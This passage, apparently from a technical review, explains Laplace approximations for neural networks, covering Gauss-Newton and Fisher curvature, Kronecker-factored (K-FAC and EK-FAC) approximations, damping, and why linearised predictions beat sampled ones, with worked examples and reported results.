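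For squared error, Λₙ is β times the identity matrix. For a softmax classifier with class probabilities p, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so the GGN has none. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that this holds even at weights that are not optimal. Adding the prior precision makes every eigenvalue at least α, so the inverse always exists.

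With two classes, Λₙ reduces to the single number p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. An example the network classifies very confidently therefore adds little curvature unless its Jacobian is large.

The discarded term multiplies the slopes gₙ by the network's second derivatives, so it vanishes if either does. The slopes vanish when the network fits every training target almost exactly. A zero total gradient is not enough, because the contributions of different examples can cancel. The second derivatives vanish when the outputs are linear in the uncertain weights, as when only the last layer is treated as uncertain. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) add in *Better Hessians Matter* that the second derivatives become negligible in very wide networks, whose outputs stay close to a first-order expansion throughout training. In ReLU networks the second derivatives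 are zero within each layer but generally not between layers, so the Hessian and the GGN agree on each layer's block and can differ elsewhere.

Back in the two-weight chain, training can reach a true minimum at θ₁ = θ₂ = √0.9. The prediction there is 0.9 rather than 1, because weight decay pulls it down. The slope is therefore −0.1, and the two matrices differ:

| Matrix, with prior | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Eigenvalues |
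|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| GGN | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 and 0.1 |

In the direction where one weight rises and the other falls, the GGN gives a variance of 10 and the Hessian a variance of 5. The output does not change to first order along this direction, so the linearised prediction is the same under both variances. But if sampled weights are run through the original network, a step of one standard deviation in this direction takes the output from 0.9 to −4.1 under the GGN and to −1.6 under the Hessian.

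*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GGN is also the exact Hessian of the loss once the network is replaced by its first-order expansion in the weights. The GGN therefore matches the linearised prediction.

### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

K-FAC starts from the Fisher information matrix, which consists of gradients rather than second derivatives. For each training input, imagine drawing a label y from the network's own predicted probabilities and computing the gradient of log p(y | x, θ). The Fisher matrix is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself, summed over the inputs:

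F = Σₙ E[∇log p(y | xₙ, θ) ∇log p(y | xₙ, θ)ᵀ], with y drawn from p(y | xₙ, θ).

Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. They use the fact that the Fisher matrix equals the GGN for the standard losses, squared error and cross-entropy. For this to hold in a classifier, the softmax must be treated as part of the loss, so that the network's outputs are the scores before the softmax.

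The *empirical Fisher* uses the actual training labels in place of the drawn ones. It saves a step, since training computes those gradients anyway, but it is a different matrix. Suppose a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is −0.1 if the label is the first class and 0.9 if it is the second. The squares are 0.01 and 0.81, and weighting them by the network's own probabilities gives

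0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09,

which is p(1 − p), the GGN's value. If the training label is the first class, the empirical Fisher records 0.01, a ninth of the correct curvature. A mislabelled example contributes 0.81, nine times too much. A network that classifies nearly all its training data correctly and confidently will therefore get too little curvature from the empirical Fisher, and error bars that are too wide. Martens and Grosse advise against it for training as well.

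Most K-FAC code draws one random label per input and runs one more backward pass through the network. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists this sampling among the remaining sources of error. The Laplace approximation computes the curvature only once, after training, so averaging over several draws is practical. Estimates from small batches are biased, so *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* computes the GGN on the full training set.

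### Diagonals and layer blocks

The GGN is as large as the Hessian. The reduction that needs the least memory keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and discards every correlation between weights. In the two-weight linear model of the first section, this removed the difference in uncertainty between the familiar and the unfamiliar input.

A less drastic approximation keeps all correlations within a layer and discards those between layers. The matrix then has one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. But the blocks are still very large. A dense layer from 512 units to 512 units has 262,144 weights, so its block has about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries, which take 275 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

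### Kronecker factors for one dense layer

A dense layer computes s = Wa, where a is the vector of its inputs and W is its weight matrix. Let g be the gradient of the log likelihood with respect to s. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies input aⱼ and feeds output sᵢ, so the gradient with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for a 512 × 512 layer, which has 262,144 weights, is therefore determined by two vectors of length 512.

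The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of the matrix A by that entry times the whole of B. Stacking the columns of the gradient into one long vector gives a ⊗ g, and the outer product of this vector with itself is

(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ.

The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is N times the average of this product over the training inputs and drawn labels. K-FAC replaces the average of the product by the product of the averages:

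N E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ N A ⊗ G, where A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].

Both factors are averages over the training data. For each layer, A is the average outer product of the layer's inputs a, which come from a forward pass. The other factor is the average outer product of the gradients, which come from a backward pass using drawn labels. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes that code that sums both factors over the data instead of averaging them has to divide the result by N. For a layer with biases, a constant 1 is appended to a, which makes A one row and one column larger.

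For the layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the two factors hold 524,288 numbers, about 131,000 times fewer than the full block, and take up about two megabytes. Because (A ⊗ G)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, only the two 512 × 512 factors need to be inverted, which takes roughly 67 million times fewer operations than inverting the full block.

### What the factors leave out

Replacing the average of a product with a product of averages is correct if the products of layer inputs, aⱼaₗ, are statistically independent of the products of gradients, gᵢgₘ. In a network they usually are not. Take a layer with a single weight and two training examples, one with a = 1 and g = 3, the other with a = 3 and g = 1. The average of a²g² is 9, but the average of a² times the average of g² is 5 × 5 = 25. K-FAC therefore overstates the curvature almost threefold, and without a prior the standard deviation is 60% of its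 correct value. If the large input had coincided with the large gradient, the true average would have been 41 and K-FAC would have understated the curvature.

Dangel and colleagues show that the GGN of linear regression is exactly a Kronecker product, because every example has the same curvature with respect to the outputs. Martens and Grosse did not expect the Kronecker approximation to become exact under any realistic assumptions. They derived a formula for the error, which is zero when the inputs and gradients are jointly Gaussian and otherwise depends on how far their distribution is from Gaussian. They tested it on a small tanh network partly trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The total error over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers was 2,894, and the formula gave an upper bound of 4,135. The departure from Gaussian statistics therefore predicts the size of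 the error well in this one network, but neither figure measures the error relative to the Fisher matrix.

Dropping the blocks between layers causes a different error. In the two-weight chain, each weight is its own layer, so the layer blocks are the diagonal entries of the GGN, both 1.0. At the training input, the full GGN gives an output variance of 0.95. The layer blocks alone give 1.8, because this approximation treats the two weights as free to vary independently, although the data fix their product. In a chain of single weights with a weak prior, it overstates the variance at the training input by a factor equal to the number of layers.

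Martens and Grosse justified the block structure by examining the inverse of the Fisher matrix. In their test network, the Fisher matrix had large entries between layers, but the entries of its inverse were small except within a layer or between adjacent layers. Discarding all entries between layers approximated the inverse reasonably well, although it approximated the Fisher matrix poorly. They measured this after adding a constant to the factors, which weakens the links between layers. Keeping the blocks for adjacent layers markedly improved the approximation to the inverse but complicated the computation. Laplace implementations generally use the simpler block-diagonal form.

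### Drawing weights and adding the prior

Ignoring the prior for a moment, the posterior covariance of one layer is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹ / N. A Gaussian with this kind of covariance is a *matrix normal* distribution, in which one matrix describes how the rows of W vary together and another describes the columns. To sample from it:

1. Find matrices L_A and L_G with L_A L_Aᵀ = A⁻¹ and L_G L_Gᵀ = G⁻¹, for instance by Cholesky decomposition.
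2. Fill a matrix Z, of the same shape as W, with independent standard normal numbers.
3. Return W* + L_G Z L_Aᵀ / √N, where W* holds the trained weights.

Each further sample needs only new random numbers and two matrix multiplications. The formula also implies that the layer's output for a new input a* has covariance (a*ᵀA⁻¹a*) G⁻¹ / N, which is large when a* points in a direction that was rare among the layer's training inputs.

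The prior spoils this simple form. The posterior precision is N A ⊗ G + αI, and a sum of two Kronecker products is not in general a single Kronecker product. One remedy is *damping*, which adds part of the prior to each factor:

(√N A + √α I) ⊗ (√N G + √α I) = N A ⊗ G + αI + √(Nα) (A ⊗ I + I ⊗ G).

The last term should not be there. It has no negative eigenvalues, so damping can only raise the precision and narrow the Gaussian. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) likewise objects that damping, though common in optimisation, artificially increases the concentration of a posterior. Martens and Grosse needed damping to keep training steps from going too far, and a step that is somewhat too short does little harm, but error bars that are too short understate the uncertainty.

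The exact sum turns out to be affordable. Let A have eigenvalues μⱼ and eigenvectors U_A, and let G have eigenvalues νᵢ and eigenvectors U_G. The matrix U_A ⊗ U_G then diagonalises the whole block, and adding αI only shifts the eigenvalues:

exact: Nμⱼνᵢ + α; damped: (√N μⱼ + √α)(√N νᵢ + √α).

Suppose α = 1, √N μⱼ = 10 and νᵢ = 0. The data then carry no information about this direction, so the exact precision and standard deviation are both 1, as under the prior. Damping raises the precision to 11, which wrongly reduces the standard deviation to 0.30.

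Sampling with the exact sum is almost as easy as before. To draw a sample, one divides each entry Zᵢⱼ by √(Nμⱼνᵢ + α), multiplies the result by U_G on the left and by U_Aᵀ on the right, and adds W*. This requires one eigendecomposition of each factor, which can be reused when α changes. The log determinant in MacKay's evidence is the sum of log(Nμⱼνᵢ + α) over all i and j.

### The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation of 2018

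Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) first applied K-FAC to the Laplace approximation in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*. They computed the two factors for each layer of a trained network, drew weights from the resulting matrix normal distributions, and averaged the original network's predictions over the draws.

Ritter and colleagues compared the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation with a diagonal one and with dropout, which switches off random units. When dropout is left on at prediction time, the spread of outputs can be used as a measure of uncertainty. The Kronecker-factored version gave better uncertainty estimates than either alternative on out-of-distribution data, and was more robust to simple adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a mistake. They also applied it to a convolutional network that was state of the art at the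 time and too large for a full Hessian to be practical.

These results come from a modified Laplace approximation. Ritter and colleagues used damping, and *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form* (Lee, Humt and colleagues, 2020) reports that they also tuned the number of data points N and the prior precision as hyperparameters. Strictly, N is fixed by the data set. Multiplying it by 25 in the formula makes the standard deviations up to five times smaller, as if the network had seen 25 times as much data.

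Immer, Korzepa and Bauer examined the damping in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020). They found that sampled predictions needed it to limit underfitting, where the averaged prediction fits the data much worse than the trained network does. Damping added precision that the posterior should not have, which helped hide a failure in the prediction step. They used undamped factors and changed the prediction method instead.

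The same factors also help when a network is trained on a sequence of tasks, where it tends to forget earlier tasks as it learns later ones. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), Ritter, Botev and Barber used the Gaussian from each task as the prior for the next. This prior penalises changes to the weights that earlier tasks determined well. Accuracy stayed above 90% across 50 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. This is indirect evidence that the factors identify the weight directions that matter, since a penalty in the wrong directions would allow forgetting or block new learning.

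### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC makes two separate errors within a layer. The eigenvectors U_A ⊗ U_G are not quite those of the true block, and the products μⱼνᵢ are not the true curvatures along them. The second error is easy to repair. Keep the eigenvectors, rotate each example's gradient into their coordinates, square it entry by entry and average over the data:

λᵢⱼ = E[(U_Gᵀ g aᵀ U_A)ᵢⱼ²].

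This is eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC. In the single-weight example above, it gives the correct value of 9, where K-FAC gave 25. The correction requires another pass over the data and, for the layer with 512 inputs and outputs, storing 262,144 more numbers. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the corrected eigenvalues are no longer products of two sets of factors, but the matrix is still diagonal in the same coordinates. Sampling and adding the prior therefore work as before, with λᵢⱼ in place of μⱼνᵢ.

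Lee and colleagues took the correction one step further. Even with the right curvatures along the wrong eigenvectors, the diagonal of the block in the original coordinates comes out wrong, yet backpropagation can supply that diagonal directly. They add a diagonal matrix D that makes up the difference:

F_layer ≈ (U_A ⊗ U_G) Λ (U_A ⊗ U_G)ᵀ + D,

where Λ holds the corrected eigenvalues. They prove that the result is at least as close to the true block as EK-FAC, which in turn is at least as close as K-FAC. The reason is simple: D removes all the error on the diagonal and leaves the other entries alone.

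"Close" means close in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the entries. Error bars depend on the inverse of the matrix, where small eigenvalues count most. An error of 1 changes the variance by 1% if the eigenvalue is 100, but can halve it if the eigenvalue is 1. A smaller Frobenius error is therefore likely to improve the error bars, but is not guaranteed to. The entries of D add up to zero because EK-FAC already gets the sum of the diagonal right. Unless they are all zero, some are negative, and the prior may be needed to keep the precision positive.

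Adding D also makes the matrix non-diagonal in the Kronecker coordinates, so exact sampling would again take time cubic in the number of weights. Lee and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the largest eigenvalues, which makes the time cubic in the number they keep.

### Convolution and attention

The derivation so far assumes that a layer uses its weights once per input. But a convolution applies the same weight matrix at every position in an image, and the linear layers in a transformer's attention blocks apply the same matrix to every token. With R positions, the gradient for one example is the sum g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_R a_Rᵀ. The outer product of this gradient with itself has R² terms, including those that pair different positions.

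Grosse and Martens had earlier extended K-FAC to convolutions by also assuming that the derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated and that the statistics are the same at every position (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* lists both assumptions). Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues replaced this case-by-case treatment with a general one in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023). The general treatment has two versions, and the choice between them depends on where the network combines the positions.

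- *K-FAC-expand* treats the R positions as R separate examples and ignores the terms that pair different positions. It suits a network whose loss has a separate term for each position, such as a language model that predicts the next token everywhere in a text.
- *K-FAC-reduce* first averages the layer inputs over the positions and sums the gradients, and only then forms the outer products. It suits a network that merges the positions before its output, such as an image classifier.

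Suppose a network applies one weight w at two positions and adds the results, so f = w(a₁ + a₂). If the inputs are 1 and −1, the output is zero for every w, so the true curvature under squared error with unit noise is 0. K-FAC-reduce gives 0, while K-FAC-expand gives 2. If both inputs are 1, the true curvature is 4, K-FAC-reduce gives 4 and K-FAC-expand still gives 2. In this network, K-FAC-expand therefore gives the same curvature for an input that determines the weight as for one that carries no information about it.

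Eschenhagen and colleagues show that, with a Gaussian likelihood, each version can be exact in its own setting for a single layer or a deep linear network. Both are approximations for ordinary networks. The reduce version takes less computation because it forms one outer product per image for each factor, instead of one per position.

### How accurate the factors are

Hong and colleagues measured how much error each approximation adds in going from the Hessian to K-FAC. They studied influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. An influence function multiplies the inverse Hessian by a gradient on each side, and the variance of a linearised prediction multiplies it by a Jacobian on each side, so errors in the inverse affect both similarly.

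They trained small tanh networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. To measure the error, they multiplied training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checked how far the result was from the original gradient. For a network eight layers deep and 16 units wide, the steps accounted for these shares of the total error:

| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
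|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| GGN to layer blocks | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

The wrong eigenvalues were the largest source of error after 10 and 100 epochs. EK-FAC corrects them but requires one more pass over the data. Once training was nearly complete, the GGN was almost indistinguishable from the Hessian, as expected in theory for a network that fits its training targets closely.

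A small error in the matrix could still badly degrade the estimates. Hong and colleagues retrained networks about 5,000 times per setting to test how well influence estimates predicted the real effect of removing data. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN caused 72% of the total loss in quality, though it contributed only 3.5% of the matrix error. After 1,000 epochs, it caused 5% of the loss in quality, while discarding the links between layers caused 47%. For the Laplace approximation, this suggests that the GGN is safe after thorough training but risky after early stopping. It also suggests that ignoring links between layers is an important weakness of K-FAC in deep networks, which eigenvalue correction does not fix.

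Hong and colleagues used no prior or damping and discarded eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻⁴. The Laplace approximation, by contrast, adds α to every eigenvalue, which masks errors in the small ones. Hong and colleagues also didn't test convolutional networks or transformers, so the percentages may be quite different in the networks people use today.

Researchers do not all agree that this accuracy matters for predictions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) argues that the exact structure of the covariance matters much less than one might expect. It cites the 2021 comparisons by Daxberger and colleagues, in which diagonal and last-layer approximations often matched or beat more faithful ones. This may be because tuning the prior precision can correct the overall width of a badly shaped Gaussian, and average scores on familiar test data mostly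 reflect that width.

Faller and Martin, by contrast, found that K-FAC gave a lower ECE than the diagonal on two of three data sets. They used either K-FAC or the diagonal to select a small number of directions in weight space, then applied the GGN within those directions, so the two versions differed only in the directions selected. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, K-FAC with 120 directions lowered the trained network's ECE from 0.041 to 0.010, while the diagonal lowered it only to 0.039. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.029 with K-FAC and to 0.037 with the diagonal. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 100 directions, K-FAC raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.048, while the diagonal lowered it to 0.038.

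## Predicting with the linearised network

Averaging a neural network's outputs over weights drawn from a Gaussian, the obvious way to predict with it, often gives far worse predictions than using the trained weights alone. Lawrence described this failure in a 2001 Cambridge thesis, and it has recurred in experiments since. For example, Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, trained a small network to separate two classes of points in the plane. It classified 86.7% of the test points correctly with its trained weights, but only 59.5% when its outputs were averaged over 100 draws from its Laplace posterior.

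Accuracy returned to 87.0% when they kept the Gaussian but replaced the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. This is puzzling because the expansion is a further approximation, which one would expect to make the predictions worse.

### From a Gaussian over weights to a Gaussian over outputs

Expand the network's output around the trained weights θ* and drop everything beyond the first-order term:

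f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*).

The Jacobian J(x) has one row per output and one column per weight. The expansion is linear in the weights but depends on the input x in a complicated way, through both f(x, θ*) and J(x).

Under the Laplace posterior, θ − θ* is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian too, so the output has

mean f(x, θ*) and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ.

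The mean of the Gaussian over the network's outputs is the trained network's prediction, and its covariance represents the epistemic uncertainty. In regression, adding the noise variance σ² to this covariance gives the predictive variance for a new target value. A classifier still has to turn the Gaussian over its scores into class probabilities.

The two-weight chain of the previous section shows how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. Its output is θ₁θ₂x, its one training example has input 1 and target 1, and both trained weights equal √0.9. With the GGN as curvature, each weight has variance 5.26 and their covariance is −4.74. At the training input, the linearised prediction has mean 0.9 and variance 0.95. The sampled prediction has a very different mean, because the average of a product of two random numbers is the product of their averages plus their covariance:

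0.9 − 4.74 = −3.84.

The sampled prediction thus misses the target of 1 by almost 5 on the model's only training example. Using the exact Hessian instead of the GGN moves the mean to −1.3, which is still poor. Repeating the training example does not help either. With a hundred copies, the sampled mean under the GGN is −4.0, because the copies determine only the product of the weights, not how it is divided between them.

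The linearised prediction needs more computation per input. For a network with ten million weights and ten outputs, the Jacobian has 10⁸ entries, which take up 400 megabytes at 32-bit precision for each test input. Software can avoid storing the matrix by computing products with it directly. Once the output covariance is available, sampling from the prediction takes little computation because each sample consists of ten outputs rather than ten million weights.

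### The delta method

Statisticians call the same formula the *delta method*. If an estimate of θ varies from one data set to another with covariance Σ, then a smooth function of that estimate has a variance of approximately JΣJᵀ. The delta method describes how much the prediction would change if we collected the data again, while the Laplace approximation describes which predictions remain plausible given the data we have.

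Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, work out the consequences of this difference for networks trained with squared error and weight decay. Let F be the sum of JₙᵀJₙ over the training inputs, and let λ be the weight-decay strength relative to the noise, so that λ = ασ². For a single output, the two variances are

Laplace: σ² J (F + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ

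repeated sampling: σ² J (F + λI)⁻¹ F (F + λI)⁻¹ Jᵀ.

The second formula counts only the variation that comes from noise in the targets. Where the data determine the weights well, the extra factor F(F + λI)⁻¹ is close to 1 and the formulas agree. They differ where the data barely constrain the weights. In the two-weight linear model of the first section, where all twelve examples had the input (1, 1), both give a standard deviation of 0.28 at that input. At the unfamiliar input (1, −1), the Laplace formula gives 1.41 and the repeated-sampling formula gives 0. Weight decay sets the difference between the weights to zero whatever the noise, so the prediction there never varies, although it may well be wrong.

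Nodet and George derive a second estimator, which replaces the common noise variance σ² with the squared error on each training example, adjusted for how strongly that example affects its own prediction. This estimator responds to noise concentrated in one part of the data. They tested it on two-class tasks made from FashionMNIST, in which one type of garment had random training labels. Dividing the second variance by the first separated test images of that garment from the rest with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for the first variance alone. For identifying a garment missing from the training data, the two variances had AUROCs of only 0.69 and 0.68.

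Nodet and George ranked CIFAR-10 test images by uncertainty to find those that a residual network had misclassified. The second estimator, with eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.88 for an ensemble of ten networks. It takes minutes to compute, whereas they estimate that the ensemble would take hours for a vision transformer. They also cite 2025 work by Schmitt and colleagues in which similar delta estimators gave useful results for networks with millions of weights, even with a diagonal approximation to the curvature.

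### Why the posterior belongs to a linear model

In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer offered an explanation for the puzzle. As noted in the previous section, the GGN is the exact curvature of the loss for the linearised network, so computing the posterior from the GGN implicitly replaces the original network with its linearised version. Running the original network with weights drawn from that posterior then combines the posterior of one model with the predictions of another. On this view, predicting with the linearised network adds no further approximation, because it uses the same model throughout.

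The argument separates two steps that earlier work had treated as one. Linearisation changes the model, and Laplace's method then approximates the posterior of the changed model. One can therefore improve the second step without changing the first. In practice, training stops before it reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so the trained weights are not quite the best weights for the linearised model. Finding the best ones is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. Immer and colleagues call this *refinement*. It requires the Jacobians of all the training examples at every iteration, so they could use it only for small networks.

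Consistency is a good reason to prefer the linearised prediction, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Practitioners care about the original network, and a consistent analysis of a different model could still give poor answers. The chain example also underfits with the exact Hessian, where there is no such mismatch, so the Gaussian itself must contribute to the failure.

A second example from Immer and colleagues shows what that is. They fitted the function

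f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b)

to points labelled 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, with the sigmoid of f as the probability of label 1. Only positive slopes w fit these data. Using a long Monte Carlo simulation, they found that the true posterior for w is skewed, with no mass below zero. The Laplace posterior is symmetric around the trained value, so part of it lies over negative slopes.

Suppose the trained values are w = 1 and b = 0, and take the input x = 2. The trained output is 5 tanh(2) = 4.82, and its derivative with respect to w is 0.71. Now draw w = −0.5 from the part of the Gaussian where the true posterior has no mass:

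original network: 5 tanh(−1) = −3.81, or a probability of 2% for label 1

linearised network: 4.82 − 1.5 × 0.71 = 3.76, or a probability of 98%.

The correct label is 1. At the bad draw, the original network's prediction reverses. The linearised network's output barely changes, because it is extrapolated from the trained value of w, around which the original output is nearly flat. Linearising helps here because the prediction no longer depends on the original network's behaviour at weight settings that the Gaussian should not have included.

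### Error bars between clusters of data

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) made the first systematic comparison of the two predictions, for regression, in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained networks with 50 tanh units on two separated clusters of points from a noisy sine wave, to test whether each method became less certain in the gap between the clusters. The linearised error bars were narrow at the clusters and wide between them, as were those from a long Monte Carlo simulation. The sampled error bars would have filled the whole plot, so Foong and colleagues left them out of it.

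*Mean-field variational inference*, a popular alternative that also fits a Gaussian to the posterior but treats all weights as independent, did not widen its error bars in the gap. Foong and colleagues explain that for predictions to be uncertain in the gap and certain on both sides, a change in one weight must be offset by changes in others so that the curve still passes through the data. Independent weights cannot do this. For a network with one layer of ReLU units and fixed input weights, they proved that independent output weights give a variance that is a convex function of the input, so it cannot be higher in the middle of a gap than at both edges.

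They then built harder versions of nine standard regression data sets. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by that variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. The methods differed little on most data sets, but the trained network and the mean-field method failed badly on *energy* and *naval*. The table gives the NLL for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. The NLL can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed 1.

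| Method | Energy, middle third | Naval, middle third | Naval, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 104.5 | 260.3 | −5.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 100.2 | 385.3 | −5.8 |
| Sampled Laplace | 14.1 | −2.2 | −3.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.5 | 15.7 | −6.4 |

On ordinary test sets, the linearised prediction had a lower NLL than the sampled one for all nine data sets, though on some only slightly. In the gaps it avoided the worst failures, which Foong and colleagues took as the main argument for it. But it was still far too confident on naval, where the sampled prediction did much better. Wide error bars worsen the NLL when the network is accurate but improve it when the network is badly wrong. With two hidden layers, the linearised prediction did better on naval, with an NLL of 20.8 compared with 52.0 for the sampled one.

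### Image classification

Immer and colleagues extended the comparison to classifiers. They chose the prior precision separately for each method on validation data and used K-FAC for the curvature. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how well uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The damped version, from Ritter and colleagues, adds precision that the posterior should not have.

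| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUC for foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampled | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled, with damping | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives an NLL of 2.303, so the sampled prediction had lost most of what the network had learned. Its ECE looks acceptable only because a model that is nearly always unsure and usually wrong is fairly well calibrated.

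Linearisation fixed this completely. The linearised prediction was clearly better than the trained network at detecting foreign images, but its ECE was higher, at 0.084 against 0.066. The damped sampled prediction had a lower NLL and ECE than the linearised one. On FashionMNIST, the linearised prediction did better than the trained network on all four measures, with an ECE of 0.012 against 0.017.

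The linearised prediction also had a lower NLL than the sampled one on each of eight small classification data sets, often by a wide margin. Compared with the trained network, its NLL was lower on three data sets, slightly higher on four, and much higher on a set of handwritten digits (0.250 against 0.094). Refinement reduced the NLL on the digits to 0.150 but raised it on all three data sets where linearisation had improved on the trained network.

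In 2023, Bergamin and colleagues found a similar pattern in small convolutional networks trained on 5,000 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST. On MNIST, the ECE was 0.011 for the trained network, 0.063 for the linearised prediction and 0.421 for the sampled one. On FashionMNIST, it was 0.017, 0.032 and 0.316. Linearising thus reliably fixes the poor predictions that sampling produces, but whether it improves on the trained network's own probabilities depends on the data set and the choice of prior.

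### Redundant weights as a rival explanation

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to redundancy in the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weight into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged, so a curve of weight settings corresponds to the same function. The true posterior can follow that curve, but a Gaussian extends along a straight line that touches the curve at the trained weights and then leaves it.

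In the two-weight chain, all settings with θ₁θ₂ = 0.9 give the same function and form a hyperbola. Moving along the hyperbola leaves the output at 0.9, but moving one standard deviation along its tangent under the GGN changes the output to −4.1, as the previous section showed.

Roy and colleagues generalise this by splitting every draw from the Gaussian into a part in the *kernel* of the GGN, the set of directions the matrix maps to zero, and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, moving within the kernel changes no output on any training input, so the kernel part has no effect on the linearised predictions there. It still affects the original network's predictions through higher-order terms, and the effect can be large because the Gaussian is as wide as the prior in these directions.

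Some directions in the kernel change the network's output on new inputs but not on the training inputs, so the posterior's spread along them makes predictions uncertain away from the data. The difference between the weights in the two-weight linear model is one such direction. Removing the kernel from the posterior would therefore stop the underfitting but also remove much of the useful uncertainty. Raising the prior precision has the same drawback to a lesser degree. In the chain, increasing α from 0.1 to 10 after training brings the sampled mean back to 0.89, but also cuts the linearised variance at the training input from 0.95 to 0.15.

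To test their account, Roy and colleagues kept the network fixed and increased the amount of training data, which shrinks the kernel. Underfitting became less severe, as they had predicted. The result supports the account but does not isolate the cause, since more data also narrow the Gaussian in the other directions.

Redundancy does not fully explain the underfitting, because the sampled prediction also underfits for f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b), where no two settings of w and b give the same function. There, the cause is a skewed posterior and a function that bends sharply. More generally, sampling fails when the Gaussian is wide in a direction where the output has a small slope but high curvature. In a large network, redundant weights create many such directions, and saturated units create others.

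If this is right, the original network should predict well when the draws follow its curvature. Roy and colleagues tested this with a random walk they call *Laplace diffusion*. Each draw starts at the trained weights and takes many small random steps. Each step uses the GGN recomputed at the current weights and moves only in directions that change the training outputs. They show that the linearised Laplace approximation corresponds to a single step.

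The diffusion reached an accuracy of 98.7% on MNIST with the original network making the predictions, compared with 92.6% for the linearised prediction and 14.6% for the sampled one. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 90.5%, 86.3% and 71.7%. The network's nonlinearity is therefore not a problem in itself. It is less clear how much the diffusion improves on linearisation, because all three methods had to use the same prior precision and the linearised prediction is sensitive to that choice. The study's calibration errors are also hard to compare with those from other studies. For the diffusion on MNIST, the average confidence was 98.8% and the accuracy 98.7%, so the ECE as defined in the first section cannot exceed about 0.025, but Roy and colleagues report 0.137.

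The diffusion also depends on the GGN itself. Diagonal and layer-block approximations have a different kernel from the GGN, and Roy and colleagues say it is unclear whether they suit the method.

### Bending the samples to fit the loss

Bergamin and colleagues also keep the original network, but change where the draws land. Imagine the loss as a landscape over the space of weights. The ordinary Laplace approximation draws a random displacement and moves that far in a straight line, even if the line climbs a steep slope. *Riemannian Laplace* treats the displacement as a starting velocity and follows the landscape's surface for one unit of time:

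1. Draw a vector v from the usual Laplace Gaussian, centred at zero.
2. Start at the trained weights with velocity v.
3. Follow a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, by solving a differential equation numerically.
4. Use the weights at the end of the path as the draw.

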